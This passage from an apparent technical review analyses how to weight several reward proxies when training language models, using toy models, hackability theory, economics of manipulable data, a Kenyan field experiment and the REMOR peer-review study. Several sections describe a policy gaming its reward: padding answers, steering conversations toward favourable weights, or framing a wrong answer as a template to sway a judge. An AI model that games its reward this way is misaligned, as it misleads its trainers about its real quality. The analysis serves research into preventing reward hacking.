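Because the weights sum to one, another unit of real work raises the score by 1 and costs $x$, so the policy stops at $x = 1$. Another unit of gaming on proxy $i$ raises the score by $w_i$ and costs $g_i/m_i$, so the policy stops at $g_i = m_i w_i$. The true value is then

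$$V = 1 - 0.5\,(m_1 w_1 + m_2 w_2)$$

The policy does the same amount of real work under every weighting. The weights decide only how much it games each proxy.

| How easily the policy can game A and B | Weights 0.70 and 0.30 | Equal weights | All weight on the proxy that is harder to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A easily, B hardly (3 and 0.5) | −0.12 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| A hardly, B easily (0.5 and 3) | 0.37 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
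| Both the same (1.75 and 1.75) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The predictive weights of 0.70 and 0.30 do worse than equal weights when the more accurate proxy is easier to game, and better when the less accurate proxy is easier to game. The proxies' random errors average to zero over many answers, so accuracy affects what the policy maximizes only through the weights it determined.

Stronger optimization makes the choice of weights more important. If the team divides all the costs by a number $t$, the policy does $t$ times as much work and $t$ times as much gaming. Suppose also that small amounts of gaming do little harm and large amounts do a lot, so that the harm is 0.1 times the sum of the squared $g_i$. The true value is then

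$$V = t - 0.1\,t^2\,(m_1^2w_1^2 + m_2^2w_2^2)$$

which first rises with $t$ and then falls. When A is the easier proxy to game, the true value peaks at 0.57 under the predictive weights, at $t = 1.14$, and at 1.08 under equal weights, at $t = 2.16$. When B is easier to game, the predictive weights allow a peak of 2.62, at $t = 5.25$. Real training runs have followed a similar course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

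Whether accurate proxies tend to be easy to game is an empirical question. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied metrics that score a text by comparing it with a reference text in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. They used seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, four of which had human ratings. They also altered the texts in ways that should not earn a higher score, for instance by adding the same filler sentences to each one or by exaggerating every claim. A language model acting as judge agreed best with the human ratings, but these alterations could raise the scores it gave. They had much less effect on metrics based on *mutual information*, which estimate how much a text reveals about the reference.

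A team that fitted weights to those human ratings would probably give the judge a large weight, as in the unfavourable row of the table. The tests may understate the problem, since Xu and colleagues wrote the alterations in advance, while training a policy searches for any alteration that raises the score. A metric also passed if its score did not rise significantly, so the tests could have missed a small increase. But the best of their new metrics was the most robust overall and still competitive on agreement with people, so accuracy and resistance to gaming don't always conflict.

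### Giving gameable proxies less weight

Economists have worked out how much weight to put on data that people can manipulate. In the model of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a designer scores many agents, as a search engine ranks websites. Each agent has a natural level $\eta$, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability $\gamma$. If the designer puts weight $\beta$ on the observed data, the agent raises it in proportion to that weight:

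$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

The added term has the same form as $g_i = m_i w_i$. In their worked case, $m = 1$, and $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. With the best constant added to the score, the mean squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the cost of using too little of the data and the second is the noise from gaming.

| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
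|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Regression on data from before anyone games | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimizes the error after gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight fitted by regression to data from before the gaming is no better than ignoring the data once agents respond to that weight. Refitting on the gamed data removes most of the damage, but the best weight is lower still. A weight of 0.68 fits the gamed data exactly, so lowering it slightly worsens the fit by almost nothing, but reduces gaming enough to make the data noticeably more informative.

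The designer has to commit to the lower weight. With the weight at 0.59, a new regression would give 0.74, and a team that trusted that estimate would raise the weight and bring back the gaming. Frankel and Kartik describe their argument for smaller weights as "orthogonal to concerns about model overfitting", so a team with unlimited preference data would still have this reason to reduce the weight on a gameable proxy. The adjustment also differs from forecasters' shrinkage because it moves the weight toward zero instead of toward equal weights.

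Under GRPO, reducing all the weights by the same factor has no effect, so a reward designer needs to know which weights to reduce more than others. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the analysis to several features combined in one linear score. In his model too, an agent distorts each feature by its weight times the agent's ability to distort it. Suppose two features measure a quality that has a variance of 1. Each has independent noise with a variance of 1, and the ability to game feature $j$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$ across agents. If the designer can commit to the weights, the best ones satisfy

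$$1 - b_1 - b_2 = b_j + 2\sigma_j^2 b_j^3$$

for both features. Regression on ungamed data gives each feature a weight of 1/3. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 1$, the solution is 0.31 for each. If $\sigma_2$ rises to 2, the weights become 0.33 and 0.26, or 56% and 44% of their total. Making gaming ability twice as variable on one feature therefore shifts the weights only moderately.

Ball also compares the best weights with those from a regression on the gamed data. When the features' errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are reduced most, as a proportion of the regression weights, for features that are very accurate or on which gaming ability varies a lot. An accurate feature still gets more weight than a noisier one that is equally open to gaming, but its advantage is smaller than in the regression.

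These results support the direction of the adjustment better than its size. Gaming is harmful in both models only because some agents are better at it than others. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount and lose no information. In reward training, even uniform gaming is harmful. If a policy pads every answer with 100 useless words, the ranking of the answers stays the same, but users have to read the padding.

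### Whether fitted weights are something new to exploit

A policy can already exploit errors in the reward models. Whether fitted weights add another source of errors to exploit depends on whether the team fixes the weights before training, lets them vary with the prompt, or lets them vary with the answers.

If the weights are fixed, no answer can change them. Suppose the proxies are perfect measures of separate components and the true objective is their sum with weights $w^*$. A policy trained with weights $\hat w$ can then gain from the difference

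$$\sum_k (\hat w_k - w_k^*)\,r_k$$

by finding answers that do well on the components with too much weight. Equal weights leave the same kind of gap, with $1/K$ in place of $\hat w_k$. Fitting the weights therefore changes the size and direction of the error without giving the policy a new way to influence its score.

Skalse and colleagues show how hard it is to avoid such errors entirely. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. Suppose training can nudge the policy's average scores on the components in any direction, and consider the direction

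$$d = \frac{\hat w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert} - \frac{w^*}{\lVert w^*\rVert}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the vector $w$. Unless $\hat w$ is a positive multiple of $w^*$, a small step along $d$ raises the weighted sum and lowers the true value. Almost any wrong set of weights is therefore hackable, and equal weights are hackable unless every component really matters equally. The theorem is more general. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them makes no distinctions.

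Restricting the policies can help. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives each room a weight of 1. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, respectively, the proxy never reverses the true order of two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

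Even the safe case is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen, and another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom 20% of the time. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, at 1.2 to 1, but when the kitchen is worth 2, the first has the higher true value, at 2 to 1.3. A language model that samples its answers can vary its probabilities in this way, so the negative result is the more relevant one.

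However, hackability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a slight error in the weights from a large one. If the true weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the true objective favors giving up a unit of correctness only for more than nine units of brevity. Equal weights would reward the policy for making that trade for anything more than one unit of brevity, and fitted weights of 0.88 and 0.12 for anything more than about 7.3. Both weightings are hackable, but the fitted one rewards a harmful trade only if it gains between 7.3 and 9 units of brevity, a much narrower range than 1 to 9.

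*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. If the reference policy in the gaming example does no work and no gaming, its true value is zero. When A is easy to game, optimizing the predictive weights then does worse than the reference, with a true value of −0.12, while optimizing equal weights does better, with 0.125.

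There is also a limit on how much harm wrong weights can do on their own. If every component score lies between 0 and 1 and measures its component perfectly, training on $\hat w$ instead of $w^*$ costs at most

$$\sum_k \lvert \hat w_k - w_k^* \rvert$$

in true value. The policy that training finds is at least as good under $\hat w$ as the truly best policy, so the best policy can be ahead only by as much as the two weightings differ. In the earlier example of guessing instead of reasoning, equal weights had a total error of 0.8 and the policy lost 0.71. With fitted weights of 0.88 and 0.12, it could lose at most 0.04, however hard the team trained.

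For components with good measures, precise fitted weights leave a policy less to exploit than equal weights do. But the team needs precise weights on every component, including those that rarely distinguish existing answers. An error as large as the uncertainty Liang and colleagues found in the weight on style and language would make the limit almost useless. The limit also doesn't apply in the gaming example, where the proxies themselves become inaccurate.

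### Components with a weight of zero

Giving a relevant feature zero weight can be much worse than giving it too little. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that optimizing a proxy that includes only some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The main assumptions are that each feature has decreasing marginal utility and that improving some features comes increasingly at the expense of others.

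For example, suppose a policy divides three units of effort among three qualities, and the true value is the sum of the logarithms of the amounts. An equal split gives a true value of 0. If the proxy gives the third quality no weight, the policy keeps moving effort from it to the other two.

| Effort on the third quality | Proxy, which counts the first two | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
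| 0.1 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

The proxy cannot exceed 0.81, but the true value falls without limit as the policy removes the last of its effort from the third quality. The limit in the previous section doesn't apply because the logarithm has no lowest value. If the weights were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 instead, the policy would keep 10% of its effort on the third quality, and the true value would be −0.60 however long training went on.

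Equal weights keep every quality that has a proxy on the team's list in the reward. Fitted weights may not, because methods that forbid negative weights often set some weights to exactly zero, as in Conflitti and colleagues' forecasts. Dropping a nearly redundant measure from a prediction is harmless and sometimes helpful, but dropping it from a reward allows the policy to neglect whatever the measure was tracking. A team could prevent this by setting a positive minimum weight for each component, which would slightly reduce the reward's agreement with preferences.

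Neither approach helps with qualities missing from the list. An equally weighted rubric with ten criteria still puts zero weight on every quality it omits, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also applies to those omissions.

### Weights read from the prompt

Some reward models set the weights separately for each prompt, as ArmoRM's gating network does. The policy normally doesn't control the prompt, so the weights are fixed by the time it starts to answer. GRPO also compares only answers to the same prompt, so the answers it compares share one set of weights.

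The policy still can't change the weights, but errors in them that cancel when averaged over prompts no longer cancel after training. In the earlier example, the policy could reason (right 90% of the time, never brief) or guess (always brief, never right). Suppose the true weight on correctness is now 0.7 for every prompt. A gating network estimates it at 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.5 for the rest, so its average estimate is correct. Where the estimate is 0.9, the policy reasons and achieves a true value of 0.63. Where it is 0.5, guessing scores 0.50 and reasoning 0.45, so the policy guesses and achieves a true value of 0.30. The average true value is 0.465, compared with 0.63 if the average weight were used for every prompt.

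The policy normally cannot influence the weights, but long conversations may be an exception. The model's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, so a policy trained on whole conversations could in principle steer them toward topics where the weights favour what the policy does easily. For example, it might turn a request for a calculation into a friendly chat if the network gives correctness less weight in friendly chats.

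### Weights that the policy can move

A policy can influence the weights directly if they depend on its answer. The score is then

$$\sum_k w_k(x,y)\,r_k(x,y)$$

and an answer can raise it by improving on a criterion or by shifting weight to criteria on which it already does well. Suppose a judge model reads each answer before deciding how much the criteria should count. With weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format, a wrong but tidy answer scores 0.3. If the answer presents itself as a template for the user to complete, the judge might reverse the weights, and the score would rise to 0.7 without any improvement on either criterion. Neither fixed nor prompt-dependent weights allow this.

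Some rules with answer-dependent weights make exploitation harder. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious way to combine $K$ reward models. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They replace the average with

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls the degree of caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. A small increase in $r_k$ raises the total by that increase times

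$$\frac{e^{-r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}}$$

so the reward models that rate the answer lowest have the most weight.

With $\beta = 1$ and two reward models that give an answer 2 and 0, these weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If the policy exploits a flaw in the first model to raise its score to 3, the total rises by only 0.08, compared with 0.5 under a plain average. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, in which the signs in the exponent and in front of the logarithm are positive. Under that version, the same exploit raises the total by 0.92. The policy can change the weights under both rules, but the cautious rule gives less weight to a model when the policy inflates that model's score alone. This result is theoretical, and the rule suits rival measures of the same quality better than measures of different components, because the component with the lowest score may matter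 little.

Weights can also depend on statistics collected during training, such as the score variances that DIVA uses. For a yes-or-no criterion with a pass rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when half the answers pass to about 0.05 when 95% pass. A criterion therefore loses most of its weight once the policy learns to satisfy it almost every time, and the policy may then satisfy it less often until the variance rises again.

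This gives a policy less control over the weights than it would have if a judge weighted each answer separately. One answer in a group of eight contributes only an eighth of the group's statistics, and all eight answers share the resulting weights. A policy therefore gets little direct reward for changing the weights, but they can still drift as its behaviour changes.

A team that refits its weights between training runs creates a slower version of the same feedback. In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, a designer who starts with a weight of 1 and refits after each response would get 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73 before settling at 0.68. Refitting cuts the error there by about two thirds, but each early correction overshoots. Refitting also requires new labels that show the true value of the gamed answers. If the tricks that raise the proxy scores also fool the labelers, refitting could reinforce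 the gaming.

### Errors that all the proxies share

Changing the weights can shift influence from a bad proxy to a better one, but it cannot reduce an error that all the proxies share. In the gaming example, suppose the policy can also do something that raises both proxies at once, such as writing longer answers. Each proxy then equals $x + g_0 + g_i$, where $g_0$ is the shared gaming and carries a penalty of $g_0^2/(2m_0)$. Because the weights sum to one, each unit of shared gaming raises the score by a full unit, and the policy chooses $g_0 = m_0$ whatever the weights are. With $m_0 = 1$ and the same harm per unit as before, every entry in the earlier table falls by 0.5. The entry for equal weights falls from 0.125 to −0.375, and the entry for the predictive weights falls from −0.12 to −0.62.

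More cautious ways of combining the proxies don't help either. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates an answer by the same amount, the mean, the median and the minimum are all too high by that amount. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't correct this, because the shared error doesn't make the models' scores differ any more.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much error reward models share. For each of three model sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data for each task, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, so weights fitted to their accuracy would have been almost equal.

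The reward models behaved much less alike under optimization. Two reward models fine-tuned from different pretrained models chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model rated each other's winners more favourably than other reward models did. This suggests that they shared errors from pretraining that the preference data had not removed.

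Averaging reward models should help more when they are built from different base models. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time and used the result for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and, as expected, ensembles built from five different base models did better than those built from a single one. Taking the minimum of the five scores worked less well than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

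Even the most diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the researchers trained for factual accuracy and too long when they trained for quality, and the assistant overused stock answer formats. The ensemble members had learned from the same preference data, so they may have picked up the same misleading patterns.

A team can correct a shared error only by adding information that its proxies lack. If the team knows that every reward model favours long answers, it can measure length directly and subtract it, as ArmoRM does with its verbosity score. The team cannot subtract an error that nobody has identified, and refitting the weights on answers from before training is unlikely to reveal it.

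## Field evidence from people and companies that act on fitted weights

The gaming example in the previous section used invented numbers for how easily a policy can raise each proxy. Economists have measured this in people through a field experiment in Kenya that paid participants according to a weighted sum of what they did on their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight first reported the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and revised the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

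### Measuring the cost of gaming each behaviour

In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which score borrowers on similar data. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could record how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.

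The researchers assumed that costs rise in the same way as in the gaming example. If a shift of $s$ away from a person's habits costs $cs^2/2$, a payment of $\beta$ per action leads to a shift of

$$s = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The random payment rates make it possible to estimate $c$, because a small payment has a large effect on a behaviour that is easy to change. The last column below is calculated from the estimates of $c$.

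| Behaviour | Cost $c$ | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. For example, a direct regression gives 25 extra texts sent for each cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's theory, these differences make gamed data less informative.

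### Ordinary and robust weights

Björkegren and colleagues then fitted two sets of weights to predict characteristics such as income. They computed the ordinary weights from the flat-payment weeks with LASSO, a regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. The robust weights minimize the error expected after people respond:

$$E\big[(y_i - \alpha - \beta'(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta))^2\big]$$

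where $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$'s true characteristic warrants, $x_i$ is their natural behaviour and $C_i$ holds their costs. Nobody knows each person's costs, so the method averages over the estimated spread. Both rules used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read them on a small screen.

The ordinary rule for predicting income paid 0.63 cents per call made and 0.07 per text received, and deducted 0.40 per text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call made and nothing for texts received, and deducted 0.11 per text sent and 0.12 per evening text. At the estimated costs, the deduction for texts sent would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and about 3 fewer under the robust one.

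### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last stage, participants saw offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. The app randomly chose which characteristic to reward, whether to use the ordinary or the robust rule, and whether to disclose that rule. When it disclosed the rule, participants got the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The table pools all characteristics and gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between what people received and what their true characteristic warranted.

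| Situation | Ordinary weights, error in US dollars | Robust weights, error in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment, no reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Once people knew the rule, the robust weights had 11% less error (p = 0.021), or 21% less squared error. This comparison uses 1,246 participant-weeks under the ordinary rule and 1,298 under the robust one. A team that looked only at the flat-payment weeks would have chosen the ordinary weights.

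Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to robust weights at the same time limited the increase to 9.3% (about 8% in the 2020 version). The robust rule's own error was 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was hidden.

When the rule was hidden, the two sets of weights performed about equally well (p = 0.089). Participants knew what the app was meant to predict but not how, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when the rule was disclosed. People may still work out a hidden rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to learn a Kenyan lender's approval patterns and took 30,000 dollars in a day. A policy in training isn't given the weights either, but it receives scores for thousands of answers, so its situation is probably closer to disclosure.

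The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. For income alone, the errors under disclosure were 3.68 and 3.48 dollars, based on only 90 and 74 participant-weeks, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough, so the pooled result may overstate the benefit for a typical characteristic. They also found mistakes in their estimates of the costs and the spread of gaming ability, although under their final model the median robust rule still captured 90% of the possible improvement.

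The model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the ordinary rule it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Participants gamed the ordinary rule much less than the model predicted, so making the weights robust may have reduced accuracy more than necessary.

### Equal weights and other simple remedies

The experiment compared two sets of fitted weights but did not test equal weights. One of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations makes it possible to estimate how equal weights would do. In that simulation, the outcome depends almost entirely on one of three behaviours, which is also the easiest to game. Half the people find gaming ten times as easy as the rest. After people responded to the weights, ordinary weights had a squared error of 4,198 and robust weights had a squared error of 6.86.

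Most of that improvement comes from making all the weights smaller, which would have no effect under GRPO. By the simulation's formulas, shrinking all the ordinary weights to about 14% of their size and adjusting the constant would reduce the expected error to 8.1. The error would be 7.0 with equal weights of the best size, 6.6 with robust weights, and 10.0 if everyone were paid the same. If the costs of gaming were reversed, so that the most predictive behaviour was the hardest to game, the error would be 5.8 with the reduced ordinary weights and still 7.0 with equal weights. As in the gaming example, equal weights help only when the ordinary weights favour a gameable behaviour.

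Retraining on gamed data was unreliable. In the same simulation, the refitted weights kept alternating between heavy and light reliance on the gamed behaviour, and every new rule performed badly once people responded. In simulations with the Kenyan estimates, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining. Excluding the most easily gamed behaviours discarded the useful information that some of them still carried.

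Rough estimates of gaming costs may be enough to improve the weights. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30, but the researchers calculate that for income, weights based on them would lower the error under disclosure from 3.88 to 3.64 dollars, about four fifths of the gain from using measured costs. For intelligence, they would make almost no difference.

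A developer could imitate the single-behaviour weeks with short training runs that each reward one proxy, and measure how far that proxy rises. The results would be harder to interpret than in Kenya, where sending fewer texts did not change anyone's income, so every response to the payments was gaming. A language model rewarded for correctness may learn to give more correct answers, so the developer would need independent judgments of the answers to separate gaming from improvement.

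### Proxies fitted to past company experiments

Technology companies also fit weights that guide later decisions. They test product changes in A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. They usually care about a long-term outcome, or *north star metric*, such as how often people still visit months later. Such metrics often barely respond within a test, so teams use more sensitive short-term proxies instead, as *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) explains. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues combined three such proxies using the records of 307 A/B tests on an industrial recommendation system.

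They chose non-negative weights that sum to one and maximize the correlation between a change's true effect on the long-term outcome and its measured effect on the weighted sum:

$$\frac{w'c}{\sqrt{v\;w'(L+N)w}}$$

Here $c$ lists the covariance of each proxy's true effect with the true long-term effect, $v$ is the variance of the long-term effect, and $L$ and $N$ are the covariance matrices of the proxies' true effects and of the measurement noise. An investor who maximizes expected return per unit of risk solves the same problem, with $c$ as the returns and $L+N$ as the risk. Two proxies that are nearly identical therefore won't both get a large weight.

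The company never observes true effects, and raw correlations between measured effects can mislead. If a test happens to put more enthusiastic users in one group, both the proxy and the long-term outcome rise, even if the change did nothing. In an artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the noise has twice their variance and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of

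$$\frac{0.2 + 2 \times 0.7}{1 + 2} = 0.53$$

which makes the proxy look far better than it is. In the real tests, many proxies had noise correlations with the long-term outcome of about 0.6.

To remove the noise, the researchers estimated it for each test from the variation among its users. They then fitted a hierarchical model in which the covariance of the measured effects is the covariance of the true effects plus that test's noise. With these noise estimates, they could use all 307 tests to infer how the true effects vary.

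The best weights also depend on the size of the new test, so the method adjusts them for it. Suppose the true effects on one proxy have a correlation of 0.8 with the long-term effects, and those on another have a correlation of 0.5. In a small test, the noise variance is nine times the variance of the true effects for the first proxy and equal to it for the second. The correlations between measured and long-term effects are then 0.25 and 0.35, so the second proxy is more useful. With 100 times as many users, the correlations rise to 0.77 and 0.50, and the first proxy is more useful.

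Tripuraneni and colleagues fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been held out once. They compared their method with that of *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, which picks one fixed set of weights to maximize the *proxy score*. This score is the number of tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both change significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they change significantly in opposite directions, rescaled. Sensitivity is the share of tests with a significant result, and quality is the correlation defined above.

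| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that depend on test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Fixed fitted weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new method had 8% higher quality than the fixed weights and 17% higher than the best single proxy. The fixed weights only matched Proxy 1 on the proxy score, which they were fitted to maximize, but they produced significant results about three times as often as Proxy 1 did. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so small differences may be due to chance.

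It also doesn't test equal weights, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If the measured effects of the three proxies were uncorrelated and the team rescaled them to the same spread, a plain average would have a quality of about 0.27. Averaging only the first two proxies would give 0.31, which matches the best possible weights to two decimal places. As in Elliott and Liao's simulations, dropping a poor proxy might have provided most of the benefit of fitting. Correlated proxies would change these numbers.

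A company that launches the changes with the highest composite scores is applying optimization pressure, much like best-of-n. Over time, its teams may also learn which kinds of changes raise the score. The method assumes that future changes come from the same distribution as past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work well when conditions change a lot. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes such a case from the company's experiments. A team shipped changes that raised a proxy by 20%, but it had designed them to move the proxy directly, which broke the proxy's link with the long-term outcome. This is an anecdote about a single proxy, without published data.

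Larger tests would not solve this problem. Suppose the true effects on likes had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects on retention in past tests, and teams then start adding features that raise or lower likes without affecting retention. If these new changes in likes have three times the variance of the earlier effects, the correlation falls to 0.8/√4 = 0.4. Measurement noise lowers the correlation in the same way, but it averages out as the number of users grows, while the new changes remain because they are real effects on likes. Tripuraneni and colleagues did not separate changes aimed at a proxy from other changes, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened in the 307 tests.

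## Training on weights set in advance

Only two published studies appear to have trained one copy of a model on equal weights and another on fitted weights, and neither had people compare the two copies blind. In one, the researchers preferred the model trained on equal weights. In the other, the model trained on fitted weights scored far higher on a benchmark. A few other studies compare fitted, hand-set and model-assigned weights, but not equal weights.

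### One model, two sets of weights

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They scored each review in nine ways. Eight of the scores each measure the share of sentences that contain one element of a review, such as criticism, praise, examples or suggestions. The ninth uses METEOR, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, to compare the review with the manuscript.

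REMOR-U and REMOR-H are two versions of a model that was fine-tuned on human reviews, each then trained with GRPO. For REMOR-U, every score had a weight of 1. For REMOR-H, the weights were fitted to votes from an earlier contest, in which people saw two reviews of the same paper and chose the better one or called a tie.

The fitted weights add up to 9, and METEOR has 8.67 of that. Suggestions have 0.16, comments on importance and relevance have 0.11, and the other six scores have 0.01 each. The researchers added the 0.01 floor so that no score would drop out of the reward, but it has little effect. A rise of 0.0012 in METEOR would make up for a review going from criticism in every sentence to none at all.

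### How much the weights depended on the fitting method

Taechoyotin and Acuna tried six ways of fitting the weights and chose the one that best predicted held-out votes in five-fold cross-validation on 130 samples. They shifted and rescaled each set of weights so that the smallest was zero and they summed to 9, then applied the floor. The table shows the weight on criticism before this adjustment and three of the weights after it. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 0.33.

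| Fitting method | Criticism, before adjustment | Criticism | Suggestions | METEOR | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.20 | 0.66 | 1.54 | 2.34 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression with cross-validation | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 3.96 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression with ties (chosen) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 8.67 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression with ties, scaled | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.42 | 0.47 |
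| Constrained optimization | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 3.63 | 0.46 |
| Constrained optimization with a penalty on large weights | 0.49 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 3.70 | 0.44 |

METEOR had the largest weight under all six methods, but its share of the total ranged from 26% to 96%. The weight on criticism ranged from the floor to a sixth of the total. Plain logistic regression gave five of the nine scores a negative weight, the lowest being −0.74 for examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights unreasonable and required positive ones in the method they chose.

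Shifting the weights upward to remove the negative ones changes their ratios, so it can change which review scores higher. After the shift, the F1 score for plain logistic regression fell from 0.43 to 0.33, and the weight on criticism, which was negative in the original fit, became positive.

The F1 scores are a weak basis for choosing among the methods. The scaled linear regression's F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.47 after the adjustment, which only multiplied its weights by about 16. This scaling cannot change which of two reviews scores higher, but it presumably changed which pairs counted as ties. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect GRPO training, so the F1 scores partly measured something irrelevant to it.

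The sample was also small. A share of 0.57 from 130 votes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and picking the best of six methods overstates the winner's performance. In the earlier example with nine proxies, fitted weights needed 153 numerical labels to match equal weights, and each vote carries less information than a numerical label. Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report an F1 score for equal weights, so we can't tell whether the fitted weights predicted the votes any better.

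### What the two versions learned

The next table gives average scores over about 5,500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference.

| Reviews | Reward with equal weights | Reward with fitted weights | METEOR | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.654 | 0.285 | 0.026 | 0.212 | 0.129 |
| Model before GRPO | 2.349 | 0.276 | 0.022 | 0.231 | 0.263 |
| REMOR-U (equal weights) | 3.884 | 0.470 | 0.034 | 0.310 | 0.605 |
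| REMOR-H (fitted weights) | 2.614 | 0.670 | 0.063 | 0.169 | 0.333 |

Each version scored highest on the reward it was trained on, and did so again on papers from two other conferences. This shows that the training worked, but not which reward was better. To judge that, Taechoyotin and Acuna read some of the reviews. They found REMOR-U's comments direct and concise, and REMOR-H's reviews too long, redundant and hard to understand as a whole. They believe METEOR caused these problems.

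The formula for METEOR makes this plausible. Banerjee and Lavie, who introduced the measure in 2005, combined the share $P$ of the first text's words that have a match in the second with the share $R$ of the second text's words that have a match in the first:

$$F = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

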